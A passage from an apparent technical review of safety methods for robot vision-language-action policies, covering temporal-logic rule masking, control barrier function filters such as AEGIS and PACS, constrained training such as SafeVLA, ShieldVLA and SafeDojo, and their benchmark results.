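That test rules out dead ends if the backup policy can satisfy the rule from the starting state and the motion model is exact. Every permitted action then leaves the robot in a state from which the backup policy can still succeed, so at the next step at least the backup policy's own action is permitted. The argument resembles the one for shields, but it requires only one workable strategy instead of the full winning region. However, the software may forbid a good action because this particular backup policy can't recover from it. The method also leaves the 60 to 40 split between the passage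 and the hallway unchanged if the backup policy can obey the rule from both, so it doesn't fully condition on the rule.

Yüksel and Aksaray tested the method on the same three navigation policies. The robot had to find a laptop, visit three regions within 180 steps and stay out of two others. They trained the backup policy in two ways, called Funnel and TGPO, and ran each combination 200 times:

| Method | Rule obeyed | SPOC, task success | PoliFormer, task success | FLaRe, task success |
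|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 0% | 81.5% | 100% | 100% |
| With Funnel backup | 100% | 71.5% | 97.5% | 99.0% |
| With TGPO backup | 100% | 59.0% | 85.0% | 95.5% |

The original policies scored zero on the rule because they received no information about it. The perfect scores with a backup policy follow from the proof, since the simulated motion matched the model. The differences in task success are more informative. SPOC lost the most, probably because it learned only by imitation and performs badly when the mask pushes it into unfamiliar positions. The choice of backup policy also mattered, lowering SPOC's task success by a further 12.5 points. All these runs took place in one house with a known map. In another demonstration, the rule required the robot to look at the stove before docking at its charger, a task similar to the hot plate problem. But the robot could satisfy the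 rule by standing at the counter facing the stove, whether or not the stove was off.

### Giving the rule to the policy

All of these methods need a list of actions with scores, so they don't directly apply to a policy that turns noise into continuous motion. In *Logic-VLA*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead make the STL rule an input to the policy, alongside the images and the instruction. They started from π₀.₅, which generates actions by flow matching. A small network takes the rule as a graph, with a node for each operator and each numerical limit, and converts it into tokens for the VLA. They first trained this network to predict the robustness of recorded runs, so that its tokens would reflect what a rule means as well as how it is written.

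The VLA was then trained in two stages. It first learned to imitate runs that obeyed the rule it received. It then went through preference training on 13,494 pairs of runs with the same task and rule, where only one run in each pair obeyed. Preference losses are known to have a weakness: they can make the preferred runs less likely along with the rejected ones. The second stage therefore adds a penalty whenever the policy fits a preferred run worse than it did after the first stage.

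They tested the policy on a simulated drone in warehouses, with rules about its position over time:

| Rules in the test | Rule obeyed, before → after | Task success, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 41.3% → 82.0% | 90.5% → 89.0% |
| Familiar structure, new numbers | 50.0% → 74.8% | 93.9% → 92.2% |
| New structure | 56.8% → 82.0% | 89.3% → 87.5% |

The preference stage matters a lot, since imitation alone reached only 61.7% on the rules seen in training. Training the policy to maximise robustness directly reached 78.8%, but task success fell to 45.0%, presumably because a drone can gain robustness by staying far from every limit instead of visiting its targets. Adding the rule to the instruction as text, with the same two training stages, reached 66.5% on seen rules and 70.1% on rules with new numbers. So the graph helps, but much less on rules the policy wasn't trained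 on.

Logic-VLA needs no motion model at run time, and a designer can change the rule without retraining. But Logic-VLA doesn't guarantee that the drone will follow the rule, and the drone broke it in 18–25% of runs. That failure rate may be acceptable for a preference about routes, but not for a rule that keeps a drone away from people.

*STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rule outside the learned policy. A vision-language model translates the instruction into STL, and a conventional planner and controller carry out the task while a monitor tracks the robustness. In 49 simulated combinations of task and rule, the system completed the task safely 80% of the time, compared with 14% for SmolVLA. Part of that gap may come from the planner's explicit description of where the objects are, which SmolVLA has to infer from images. The system still broke a rule in 20% of runs.

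## Correcting and steering continuous motion

Software can replace a velocity command that exceeds a limit with the nearest one that doesn't, although it can't mask continuous velocities as it masks tokens. A control barrier function usually sets the limit.

### The nearest permitted command

A control barrier function h(x) is positive when the robot's state x is safe and negative when it is not. For a gripper near a wine glass, h can be the distance between them minus a safety margin. In its simplest form, the condition on the robot's motion is

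ḣ(x) ≥ −α h(x)

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant called the gain. The gripper may approach the glass, but it has to slow down as it gets closer.

Suppose the gripper is 10 cm from the glass, the margin is 4 cm and the gain is 2 per second. Then h is 0.06 metres, and the gripper may approach at no more than 2 × 0.06 = 0.12 metres per second. If the policy proposes 0.30 metres per second, the software cuts the speed to 0.12. At 7 cm from the glass the limit is 0.06 metres per second, and at 4 cm it is zero. If the gripper starts at 10 cm and always moves at the limit, it is still 8 mm outside the margin after one second and never crosses it.

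In three dimensions, the software solves a small optimisation problem for each command:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖²  subject to  ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x)

Here u_policy is the proposed command and u is the command the robot executes. With one obstacle and velocity commands, the solution removes only the excess speed towards the obstacle. If the policy had also proposed moving sideways at 0.10 metres per second, that sideways motion would be unchanged.

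The gain determines how early the software intervenes. With a gain of 10, it would allow 0.30 metres per second until the gripper was 7 cm from the glass. The software also has to recalculate the limit often, so checking only the first command of a chunk is not enough. In the first example, a gripper that kept moving at 0.12 metres per second would travel 6 cm in half a second, reach the margin, and then cross it.

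If the policy proposes a straight line through the glass, the gripper slows down and stalls at the margin, because this correction doesn't compute a path around the glass.

### AEGIS

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, added such a filter to existing VLAs without retraining them. Their system, AEGIS, first has to find the obstacle, because a VLA doesn't output the positions of objects. It works as follows:

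1. A vision-language model receives the instruction and a camera image, and names the one object most likely to obstruct the robot, such as a red milk carton.
2. An object detector looks for that name in the image, and the software keeps the match with the highest confidence.
3. Depth readings from two viewpoints turn the match into a cloud of points in space. The software discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre, then keeps the largest cluster.
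4. The software fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses those points. Another ellipsoid, of fixed size, represents the gripper.
5. It places a plane against the gripper's ellipsoid, between the two bodies. The distance from this plane to the obstacle's ellipsoid serves as h.
6. It solves the correction problem and sends the result to the robot. A command that already meets the condition passes through unchanged.

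The correction takes about 0.36 milliseconds, roughly 1/47 of the time the VLA takes to generate actions. That is far too little time for a vision-language model to locate the obstacle again.

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if both ellipsoids fully enclose the objects they represent. But the third step, which discards the points farthest from the centre, can break this assumption. On a wine glass, those points are likely to be on the rim and the foot, so both could end up outside the ellipsoid. A mug hanging from the gripper could also stick out of the gripper's ellipsoid.

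### Results on SafeLIBERO

Hu and colleagues created the SafeLIBERO benchmark to test AEGIS, because robots rarely hit anything in the original LIBERO tasks. They chose 16 tasks from four groups (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long) and added everyday objects as obstacles. At Level I the obstacle is near the target object, and at Level II it blocks the robot's path. Each of the 32 combinations of task and level has 50 runs with different object positions, for 1,600 runs in total. A collision doesn't end a run, so a robot can knock over an obstacle and still succeed at the task.

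They used π₀.₅ as the base policy and tested it with and without gripper rotation:

| Setting | Runs without a collision, before → after | Task success, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| No rotation, all tasks | 18.7% → 77.9% | 50.9% → 68.1% |
| No rotation, Long tasks | 12.8% → 79.6% | 35.8% → 43.8% |
| With rotation, all tasks | 17.1% → 68.9% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
| With rotation, Long tasks | 16.5% → 59.8% | 54.3% → 46.3% |

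Without rotation, obstacle avoidance rose by 59.16 percentage points, roughly quadrupling, and task success rose by 17.25 points, a relative increase of about a third. With rotation, which is closer to how a robot would normally work, avoidance rose by 51.8 points and success by 9.7.

Success rose partly because the base policy often knocked over obstacles that then blocked the target. But the two measures don't show how many runs were both safe and successful. With rotation, that share could be from 36% to 67.5%.

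Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception errors, such as naming the wrong obstacle or underestimating its size. AEGIS protects only the gripper, so the elbow or forearm can still hit something. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) and *VLPSA* (2026) extend the approach to more of the arm.

### Corrections that lead into unfamiliar states

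The fall in success on the Long tasks, from 54.3% to 46.3%, illustrates the main objection to correcting finished commands. The policy learned from demonstrations in which no filter intervened. If a filter lifts the arm over a milk carton, the policy may have to continue from a height the arm never reached in training. Hu and colleagues observed policies behaving erratically after such detours and failing to return to the task. The filter has more chances to cause this in a long task.

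*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) tested the objection more directly. A real arm sorted red blocks into a box while a person took green blocks from the same table. The paper compared a barrier-function filter, which could push the arm off its path, with a system called PACS, which could only slow or stop the arm along the path the policy had chosen. The arm succeeded in 43% of runs with the barrier function, 80% with PACS and 77% with no safety system. Plots of the gripper's path show the barrier function pushing it outside the region the demonstrations covered.

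PACS turns each action chunk into a smooth trajectory. It then repeatedly checks whether the arm could still stop safely wherever the person might move next, given limits on the person's speed and acceleration. If the check fails, the arm carries out the last stopping motion that passed. Römer and colleagues also left velocity out of the policy's input, so that moving slowly wouldn't itself make the input unfamiliar.

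The gap was larger in simulation, where average success on three tasks was 4% with the barrier function and 69% with PACS. A version of PACS that handled actions one at a time, instead of as a chunk, reached only 41%, so staying on the path does not explain all of the difference.

Braking works well when the obstacle is a person who will move away. If a wine glass is in the path, the arm stops in front of it and stays there. Römer and colleagues leave stationary obstacles to future work.

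### Steering during generation

Another response is to correct the motion while the policy is still generating it, so that the network can adapt the rest of the chunk. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, do this with π₀.₅, which refines random noise into a chunk of ten actions over ten updates. After each update, their algorithm works as follows:

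1. It adds up the velocities in the unfinished chunk to predict where the gripper would be after each action:

   pⱼ = p₀ + Δt · (a₁ + … + aⱼ)

2. For each position, it computes Bⱼ, the predicted clearance from the obstacle minus a margin of 1 cm.
3. It checks a version of the barrier condition for separate time steps:

   Bⱼ ≥ (1 − γ) Bⱼ₋₁, with γ = 0.9

The gripper may use up at most 90% of its remaining clearance in one step. If any of the ten steps fails the check, the method finds the smallest change δ to the chunk's 30 velocity values that makes all ten pass, and adds δ to the chunk. The network then takes the corrected chunk as input for its next update.

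The software checks the chunk again after the last update, so the chunk the robot executes meets the condition whenever the solver finds a solution. If the glass is eight actions away, the algorithm can bend the path from the first action instead of braking at the seventh.

English and colleagues compared their method with the AEGIS results from the setting without rotation:

| Tasks | Runs without a collision, AEGIS → steering | Task success, AEGIS → steering |
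|---|---|---|
| All 32 scenarios | 77.9% → 82.8% | 68.1% → 81.6% |
| All Long tasks | 79.6% → 82.5% | 43.8% → 76.8% |
| Long Task 1, Level I | 78% → 82% | 76% → 84% |
| Long Task 1, Level II | 94% → 80% | 48% → 90% |
| Object Task 3, Level I | 78% → 46% | 74% → 96% |
| Spatial Task 1, Level II | 86% → 90% | 88% → 70% |

They describe the overall gains as 6.3% and 19.8%, which are relative. In percentage points, they are 5.0 and 13.5.

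Steering succeeded more often than AEGIS in 26 of the 32 scenarios, including all eight Long ones, which is consistent with the objection to late corrections. The evidence that steering avoids collisions better is much weaker, because AEGIS had fewer collisions in 14 scenarios. On Long Task 1, in which the robot puts two groceries in a basket, steering nearly doubled the success rate at Level II but raised the share of runs with a collision from 6% to 20%. On Object Task 3 at Level I, nearly all runs succeeded, but more than half included a collision.

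English and colleagues suggest that their shape model underestimated the clearance some objects needed. The model treats each obstacle as a sphere, which fits a bottle poorly. It also measures the gap along the line between the centres of the gripper and the obstacle. This distance is never shorter than the true gap and is often longer. In the failed runs on Spatial Task 1, the obstacle forced the arm's joints to bend much further than usual. Like AEGIS, the method doesn't protect the arm beyond the gripper.

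Two differences make the comparison less fair to AEGIS. English and colleagues took the obstacles' positions from the simulator, whereas AEGIS had to find them with cameras. English and colleagues also seem to have allowed longer runs. Hu and colleagues stopped most tasks after 300 steps and the Long ones after 550, but in seven of the 32 scenarios the average steered run exceeded the limit. With more time, AEGIS might have matched some of the extra successes.

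### Policies with the limit built in

A filter corrects the actions of a policy that has no built-in limit on what it can propose. Designers can instead build the limit into the policy, so that every action it proposes already satisfies the limit and needs no correction.

Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, do this with a method called ATACOM. They write each rule as k(s) ≤ 0, where s is the state, and add a variable μ that measures how much room is left:

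k(s) + μ = 0, with μ ≥ 0

The states and values of μ that satisfy this equation form a smooth surface, the constraint manifold. A robot that stays on the surface obeys the rule. The policy's output u therefore doesn't drive the motors directly. It selects a direction along the surface, and the software converts that into a motor command u_s and a change in the remaining room, u_μ:

(u_s, u_μ) = −J⁺ψ − λ J⁺c + B u

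The columns of B are the directions along the surface. The first term cancels ψ, the drift that would occur without a command, such as when an obstacle moves closer. The second pulls the robot back if it has left the surface by c, with a strength set by λ. J⁺ converts both into commands. If the gripper is 10 cm from the glass and the margin is 4 cm, μ is 6 cm. As μ shrinks, the same output u moves the gripper towards the glass more slowly, and when μ reaches zero, u can't move the gripper any closer.

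Since every output is safe under the method's assumptions, a reinforcement learning algorithm can try random actions without a separate filter. In a simple simulation, the robot never hit the one fixed obstacle during training. In simulated air hockey, a seven-joint arm broke a constraint in 0.1% of training episodes, which Liu and colleagues attribute mainly to a low control rate and to motors that didn't follow commands exactly.

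Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024), in *POLICEd RL*, change the neural network instead. Their rule has the form Cs ≤ d, which places a flat boundary in the space of states. Next to the boundary is a buffer of width r, and the network's structure forces its output to be an affine function of the state there, meaning a linear function plus a constant. Training continues until every corner v of the buffer satisfies

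C f(v, π(v)) ≤ −2ε

where f gives the rate at which the state changes and ε bounds how far the robot's real motion departs from a linear approximation. At each corner, the robot must be moving away from the boundary at a speed of at least 2ε. An affine function is largest at a corner, so checking the corners covers the whole buffer. One ε covers the approximation error at the corners and the other covers the error between them.

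In a test of this method, a simulated seven-joint arm had to reach a target near a forbidden surface. It reached the target in 93.4% of 500 runs and never broke the rule. The same learning algorithm without the special structure reached the target safely in only 12.0% of runs. A policy that had the structure but was trained without a penalty for violations obeyed the rule in only 41.6% of runs. The structure makes safety easy to check, but training still has to produce a policy that passes the check.

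The theory covers only one flat boundary and a robot whose motion has no randomness. The number of corners in a box-shaped buffer doubles with each dimension of the state, so a buffer in the arm's ten-dimensional state has 1,024. A VLA that takes in camera images has far too many input dimensions for this check.

The action must also directly change how fast the robot approaches the boundary. Velocity commands do this, but acceleration commands don't, because momentum carries the robot forward for a while. *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) extends the method to such cases by using the buffer to absorb the momentum, but still requires the motion to be deterministic.

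### What the guarantees assume

None of these proofs applies to a glass that the software has missed or located incorrectly. Moving objects make this harder because the filter needs a new position at every control step, as *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) notes. The paper adds a third level to SafeLIBERO, in which obstacles move for 1.5 seconds. Liu and colleagues tested a robot among ten obstacles that circled at up to half its top speed. It reached its target without a collision in every run when it received the obstacles' exact velocities, but in only 55% of runs when it assumed they were stationary.

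These methods also need an accurate model of the robot. In the air hockey tests, violations generally became more common when ATACOM's model overstated how fast the arm could move, because the motors couldn't carry out the commands the method relied on. POLICEd RL loses its guarantee if the designers underestimate ε, and Bouvier and colleagues have no general way to bound ε for complex robots.

Even with perfect models, a safe command may not exist. If the gripper is between a glass and somebody's hand, the rule for avoiding one may require it to move towards the other. When Liu and colleagues let the ten obstacles move as fast as the robot, the success rate fell to 90% even with exact velocities, because sometimes no available action avoided all of them.

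*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) specifies that a robot with no permitted candidate action should stop, then back up to the last state that had one, then generate more candidates, and finally ask a person to take over. The paper recommends reporting how often this happens, since a robot could achieve a perfect safety record by stopping constantly. The scheme assumes that a safe stop is always available.

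The motors also have to be strong enough to carry out the correction. An arm moving at 0.30 metres per second that can brake at 0.5 metres per second squared needs 9 cm to stop. If it is only 6 cm from the margin, cutting the commanded speed to 0.12 metres per second comes too late to keep it from crossing. A hand moving toward the gripper at one metre per second requires a larger correction. In the opening example, their closing speed is limited to 0.12 metres per second, so the gripper would have to retreat at 0.88.

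### When the robot has to touch things

A rule that keeps the gripper 4 cm from every object would stop it from picking up a mug. Designers therefore have to exempt whatever the robot needs to touch. AEGIS does this by avoiding a single named obstacle, which leaves every other object unprotected.

Once the gripper touches something, force is a useful measure of danger and distance no longer is. Small position errors then have large effects. If a surface pushes back with 10 newtons for each millimetre that the gripper presses into it, a 3 mm error adds 30 newtons. Contact also changes the robot's motion abruptly, so a linear approximation fits poorly. In POLICEd RL, this makes ε large, and the condition may be impossible to meet. In a test with a pole balanced on a cart, Bouvier and colleagues kept the buffer away from the ends of the track because the state jumps there.

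*Closed-form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics* (Bagci, Bi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that limits contact force and velocity directly. At each step, the method uses the low-level controller's current state to calculate the set of permitted actions, then moves the proposed action into that set. The current state matters because a position command turns into a force when something blocks the arm. With a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre and a limit of 10 newtons, for example, the target can be at most 2 cm beyond the gripper's actual position.

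PACS can allow contact if the robot's kinetic energy is low enough. For a person's hand, Römer and colleagues used limits of 0.265 joules if the hand could move freely and 0.014 joules if the robot could trap it against something. For a moving mass of 3 kg, these limits correspond to speeds of about 0.42 and 0.10 metres per second. The limit for a fork near someone's eye was 0.001 joules. The arm stayed within its limits in every measured run of the handover and feeding tasks, although the feeding runs used a printed face with a hole for the mouth.

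These energy limits apply to impacts with people and don't determine how hard a gripper can squeeze a wine glass or whether a gentle push will tip it over. Simulation is of limited help with these questions. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a larger benchmark for VLAs, acknowledges that it can't fully reproduce real contact or hardware delays.

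## Training a policy under limits on safety cost

A run-time filter leaves the policy unchanged, so the policy keeps proposing unsafe motions that the filter has to catch. Training can change the policy itself if it measures harm separately from success and keeps the harm under a limit.

### The limit and the price of a violation

The usual formulation is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward. A CMDP adds a safety cost cₜ, such as 1 for every step on which the robot hits something, and a limit b:

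maximise J_r(π) = E [ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]  subject to  J_c(π) = E [ Σₜ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ b

Common training algorithms maximise a single quantity, so developers combine the two with a number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier:

min over π, max over λ ≥ 0, of  −J_r(π) + λ ( J_c(π) − b )

This is the same problem because, for each policy, λ takes the value that makes the expression largest. If the policy's cost is over the limit, the bracket is positive, and raising λ makes the expression grow without bound. If the cost is within the limit, the expression is largest at λ = 0, where it equals −J_r(π). Minimizing over policies therefore selects the one with the highest reward among those that meet the limit.

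In practice, the software alternates between updating the policy's parameters θ and updating the multiplier:

θ ← θ + η/(1 + λ) · ∇ [ J_r − λ J_c ]

λ ← max( 0, λ + α ( J_c − b ) )

Here η and α are step sizes. The multiplier λ is the weight on cost relative to reward. It rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls once the cost is under it. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the policy's steps from growing with λ. When λ is 1, reward and cost have equal weight, and when λ is 9, reward has a tenth of the total weight.

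If the limit is 2.32 and α is 0.035, an average cost of 11.6 raises λ by about 0.32 in one update. If the cost later settles at 1.9, each update lowers λ by only about 0.015, so λ falls much more slowly than it rose.

The simpler alternative is a fixed penalty, in which the designer chooses λ before training. In the mug task, the designer would have to work out how large a penalty makes the longer path round the glass worthwhile. With a limit, the designer states how many broken glasses per run are tolerable, and λ rises until training favours the longer path.

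### What SafeVLA counts as a violation

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied this method to VLAs. They are a different group from the developers of GRAPE, and they presented their work at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. They started from SPOC, the imitation-trained household policy, and trained it further in simulated homes. A program charged the robot for five kinds of violation:

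| Violation | What the simulator detects |
|---|---|
| Corner | A collision in a place where little of the surrounding floor is reachable |
| Blind spot | A collision with an object that is out of view but appeared in recent images |
| Fragile collection | Contact that disturbs something in a dense cluster of movable objects |
| Critical point | Disturbance of an object that a slight push would dislodge |
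| Dangerous equipment | Contact with a listed hazard, such as a gas canister or a saw |

The simulator finds objects that a slight push would dislodge by giving every object a small shove, recording which ones move, and then restoring the scene. This test would be impossible in a real kitchen, but the trained policy doesn't need such detectors at run time.

Each violation adds 1 to the safety cost, so bumping a door counts as much as knocking a knife off a table. Violations are counted at each step, so a robot that pushes against a wall for ten steps can add 10. As written, the five rules don't cover a bump against a sturdy object in plain view in open space. The description of dangerous equipment prohibits any interaction with active stovetops, so a robot told to switch off a hot plate might incur a cost for doing so.

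Safety-CHORES, the benchmark built on these rules, has three tasks: finding an object somewhere in a house, picking up an object in front of the robot, and fetching, which combines the two. The robot has two cameras and chooses among 20 actions, such as moving 20 cm or extending its arm by 2 cm. A run fails if the robot hasn't finished the task after 600 steps. Each task was tested in 171 to 200 houses that had not appeared in training.

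### Results on Safety-CHORES

Zhang and colleagues compared SafeVLA with SPOC itself, with FLaRe, which trains SPOC further on task reward alone, and with PoliFormer, a navigation policy trained only by reinforcement learning. They also tested a version of FLaRe with a fixed penalty for violations. Each cell gives the success rate, then the average cumulative cost per run:

| Policy | Find | Pick up | Fetch |
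|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | 0.430 / 13.504 | 0.860 / 10.288 | 0.140 / 13.970 |
| PoliFormer | 0.804 / 9.218 | – | – |
| FLaRe | 0.822 / 12.356 | 0.912 / 7.076 | 0.605 / 43.364 |
| FLaRe, fixed penalty | 0.750 / 4.755 | 0.918 / 7.496 | 0.450 / 18.190 |
| SafeVLA | 0.865 / 1.854 | 0.928 / 0.372 | 0.637 / 8.084 |

Zhang and colleagues report an overall cost reduction of 83.58% compared with FLaRe. This figure is based on the sum of the three task costs, so the fetch task dominates it. The reductions for the individual tasks are 85%, 95% and 81%. Average success rose by about three percentage points, which could be chance in tests of this size, but it clearly didn't fall. A second table gives the fetch cost as 8.984 instead of 8.084.

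The fixed penalty had inconsistent effects across tasks. It cut the safety cost by more than 60% when finding objects but slightly raised it when picking them up, and it lowered success at fetching by 15 points. In a separate comparison with several fixed penalties, none that kept the safety cost under the limit matched SafeVLA's success rate. With the adjustable multiplier, the safety cost when finding objects dropped below the limit within about the first million of 15 million training steps and stayed there, while success continued to improve.

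SafeVLA's limit on safety cost was 20% of the cost that FLaRe, a policy trained without such a limit, reached in training. For finding objects, the limit was 2.32. A policy that meets a limit set this way may still not be safe enough. On fetching tasks, SafeVLA still averaged about eight violations per run.

Most of the improvement came from corners and blind spots, which made up 96% of FLaRe's cost. Corner costs fell from 7.790 to 0.535 per run, and blind-spot costs from 3.730 to 1.090. Costs for fragile collections and critical points also fell. Violations involving dangerous equipment rose from 0.020 to 0.065, still below SPOC's 0.218. The numbers are so low that the rise may be chance, but nothing in the training would have prevented it. The CMDP formulation allows a separate limit for each type of violation, but the training algorithm adds the five costs together and applies a single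 multiplier, so a large drop in corner costs can outweigh a small increase in a more serious type of violation.

The training scenes mattered as well as the algorithm. When Zhang and colleagues used the same training method in single rooms without the hazards, the cost rose from 1.854 to 5.01, slightly above the fixed-penalty version, and success fell from 0.865 to 0.645. A policy that seldom encounters hazards in training incurs little safety cost, so it has little to learn from. Some of the drop in success probably came from replacing whole houses with single rooms, since the task requires searching several rooms.

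### Impossible tasks and unfamiliar scenes

Zhang and colleagues also tested the policies on tasks with new kinds of goals and unfamiliar instructions. Nearly every run failed, and the average safety cost was 71.68 for FLaRe, 14.63 for SPOC and 2.20 for SafeVLA.

SPOC's cost was nearly the same as on ordinary navigation tasks, while FLaRe's was almost six times as high. A plausible reason is that FLaRe's training rewarded only success, so the policy never learned that giving up can be better than trying again. The project page for *SafeVLA* shows FLaRe-style failures, such as a robot that drives into a harpoon and then tries to turn while touching it. SafeVLA tended to explore cautiously for a while and then stop moving. This resembles the ability to hold still that most VLAs lack, but the policy stops because continuing has incurred safety costs. It would not stop for a harmful request that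 it could carry out without breaking one of the five rules.

The limit was less reliable when the scenes looked different. Changing the colours, lighting or materials raised the safety cost on the object-finding task to between 2.49 and 3.21, which is far below FLaRe's cost but above the limit of 2.32. Even in ordinary test houses, a policy trained with the augmented Lagrangian, a variant of the training algorithm, had a cost of 3.33. The limit applies to the average cost during training, and nothing enforces it afterwards. Hu and colleagues, who developed the AEGIS filter, object to training-based methods for this reason.

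Zhang and colleagues argue that the policy learned general caution. They asked GPT-4, a language model, to propose new categories of unsafe behaviour, such as collisions with doors and walls. SafeVLA's total cost under these new rules was 0.53, compared with 11.14 for FLaRe. But the original five rules had already covered 95% to 100% of the violations in the new categories, so the test is weak evidence of caution about unfamiliar dangers. A test on 81 types of scene that differed from the training homes is more convincing. SafeVLA's average cost was 1.0 and FLaRe's was 10.5, with similar success rates. The only trial on a real robot was a picking task, for which Zhang and colleagues released videos but no counts.

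### What an average can hide

A limit on expected cost applies to the average over all runs. If 99 runs each cost 1 and one run costs 130, the average is 2.29, which meets a limit of 2.32. By this measure, the policy is slightly better than one that costs 2.3 on every run, even if the robot sweeps a shelf of glasses onto someone in the high-cost run.

SafeVLA didn't behave like this in testing. Among the runs that Zhang and colleagues plotted, none had a safety cost above 10, and the highest was about 1/35 of FLaRe's highest. That is encouraging, but a few hundred runs can't rule out a disaster that happens once in a thousand, and the training rule gives such an event no special weight.

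As one remedy, Zhang and colleagues suggest that future work limit the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst runs. In the example above, the worst 5% of runs average (130 + 4)/5 = 26.8, which is far over the limit. Estimating this average takes many more runs, because only one run in twenty counts towards it.

Another approach predicts danger at each state instead of adding up costs afterwards. Li and colleagues describe an earlier method, SORL, which trains a second network, called a safety critic, to estimate the probability of a future failure.

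### ShieldVLA: separating reward from recovery

Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, use a safety critic based on reachability, a branch of control theory that asks from which states a robot can still stay safe. Let ℓ(s) be a safety margin that is negative when state s breaks a rule. The value of a state is

V(s) = max over π of  minₜ γᵗ ℓ(sₜ)

This is the worst margin the robot will encounter if it acts as well as possible from now on. If a robot is moving towards a glass too fast to brake or swerve in time, its present margin is positive, but V is negative because no action can prevent the collision. The states with V ≥ 0 play the same role as the winning region that a shield computes. The shield's algorithm needs a model of the environment, whereas ShieldVLA learns an approximation from experience:

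Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min { ℓ(s), E [ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ] }

Here s′ is the state that follows action a. The minimum is the smaller of the present margin and the best margin still attainable. A CMDP adds costs over a run, so many small violations can outweigh a single severe one, whereas the minimum depends on the worst moment.

Training repeats the following steps:

1. The policy attempts tasks, and the software stores the camera images, actions and estimated margins.
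2. The software updates Q with the formula above.
3. For each stored image, it computes Q for the policy's average action and compares it with a threshold δ.
4. If Q is above δ, the policy receives an ordinary reward update with no safety term.
5. Otherwise the software ignores the reward and shifts the policy's action in the direction that raises Q, with strength β.
6. It raises β if the average cost per run is over a budget, and lowers it if the cost is under.

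The last step is the multiplier rule again, so ShieldVLA still uses the average-cost budget. Here, though, β has no effect where the critic predicts that the robot can stay safe, so in an open hallway, for example, the policy learns only to reach its goal.

Training still requires a margin ℓ. Tayal and Nambi have a vision-language model answer several questions about each image, such as how close the nearest obstacle is, whether the robot is heading towards it and how much room there is to manoeuvre. They add up the weighted answers and use a statistical model to convert the total into a margin. They fit this statistical model to one label per run, which records whether anything unsafe happened. The trained policy runs without the scoring model or the critic.

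They tested ShieldVLA in five simulated environments. Success here requires reaching the goal with no violation at all:

| Environment | Safe success, SafeVLA → ShieldVLA | Cost, SafeVLA → ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulated car | 22% → 32% | 2.66 → 1.30 |
| Small wheeled robot indoors | 34% → 54% | 14.60 → 6.90 |
| Safety-CHORES, find | 59% → 68% | 1.82 → 1.44 |
| Safety-CHORES, fetch | 34% → 49% | 8.98 → 5.50 |
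| Robot arm reaching past an obstacle | 34% → 45% | 13.40 → 3.50 |

In SafeVLA's own results, the success rate for finding the object falls from 86.5% to 59% under the stricter definition, which counts only runs without a violation.

Tayal and Nambi report that ShieldVLA's safety cost is 57% lower than SafeVLA's on average. From their results table, the reduction works out to 47% if each environment counts equally, or 55% if the costs are added together first. The reduction is smallest on SafeVLA's own tasks, at 21% for finding objects and 39% for fetching them.

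They also tested how much separating reward from recovery contributes. For the wheeled robot, they kept the same critic but used its estimate as a penalty at every state. This version had a cost of 7.80 and a safe success rate of 33%. Compared with SafeVLA, most of the fall in cost came from the new critic and its margins, while the separation accounted for nearly all the gain in safe success. This fits the argument that applying a penalty everywhere makes a policy too cautious to finish its task, though the result comes from a single environment.

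A cruder margin, which changed only when a collision happened, lowered both safety cost and safe success for the wheeled robot and the arm. Tayal and Nambi attribute this to the critic predicting danger too early, because a yes-or-no signal doesn't show how close a collision is.

ShieldVLA handled changes in colour and lighting better than SafeVLA. When colours and lighting both changed, its safety cost for finding objects fell to 0.77, while SafeVLA's rose to 3.27. But the wheeled robot's safety cost rose from 6.90 to 10.70. All the evidence comes from simulation, and the learned critic can be wrong, especially about dangers that were rare in training.

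### SafeDojo: practising in a learned simulation

SafeVLA and ShieldVLA both learn from violations that occur during training, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a real arm among drinking glasses. *SafeDojo* instead trains the policy inside a world model, a network that generates video of the predicted result of a proposed action chunk. For each starting image and instruction, the policy proposes 16 candidate runs, which the world model simulates eight actions at a time. One network scores every predicted frame for success. Another, the safety head, uses the world model's current internal state and the proposed actions to estimate the probability of hitting an obstacle at each of the eight steps.

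The reward r of a run is its average success score. Its cost c is the average contact probability over the 16 riskiest steps. The software then computes how far each run's reward and cost lie above or below the average of the group, in standard deviations, and combines them:

A = A_r − λ A_c

λ ← max( 0, λ + 0.05 ( average c − 0.2 ) )

Training makes runs with a positive A more likely and runs with a negative A less likely.

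Averaging only the riskiest steps keeps a long safe stretch from masking a collision. If 16 of 200 steps have a contact probability of 0.9 and the rest have none, the average over the whole run is 0.07, but the cost, averaged over those 16 steps, is 0.9. A brief collision can still stay under the limit of 0.2. A run with three steps of certain contact and no other risk has a cost of 3/16, or about 0.19.

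On SafeLIBERO, the tabletop benchmark with added obstacles, *SafeDojo* compared several methods that all started from the same OpenVLA-OFT policy. Training used only Level I, where the obstacle stands near the target object. The figures are the share of runs that completed the task without a collision:

| Method | Level I | Level II |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 39.0% | 43.4% |
| AEGIS filter | 28.5% | 30.5% |
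| SafeVLA's method | 45.0% | 49.5% |
| SafeDojo | 53.3% | 49.6% |

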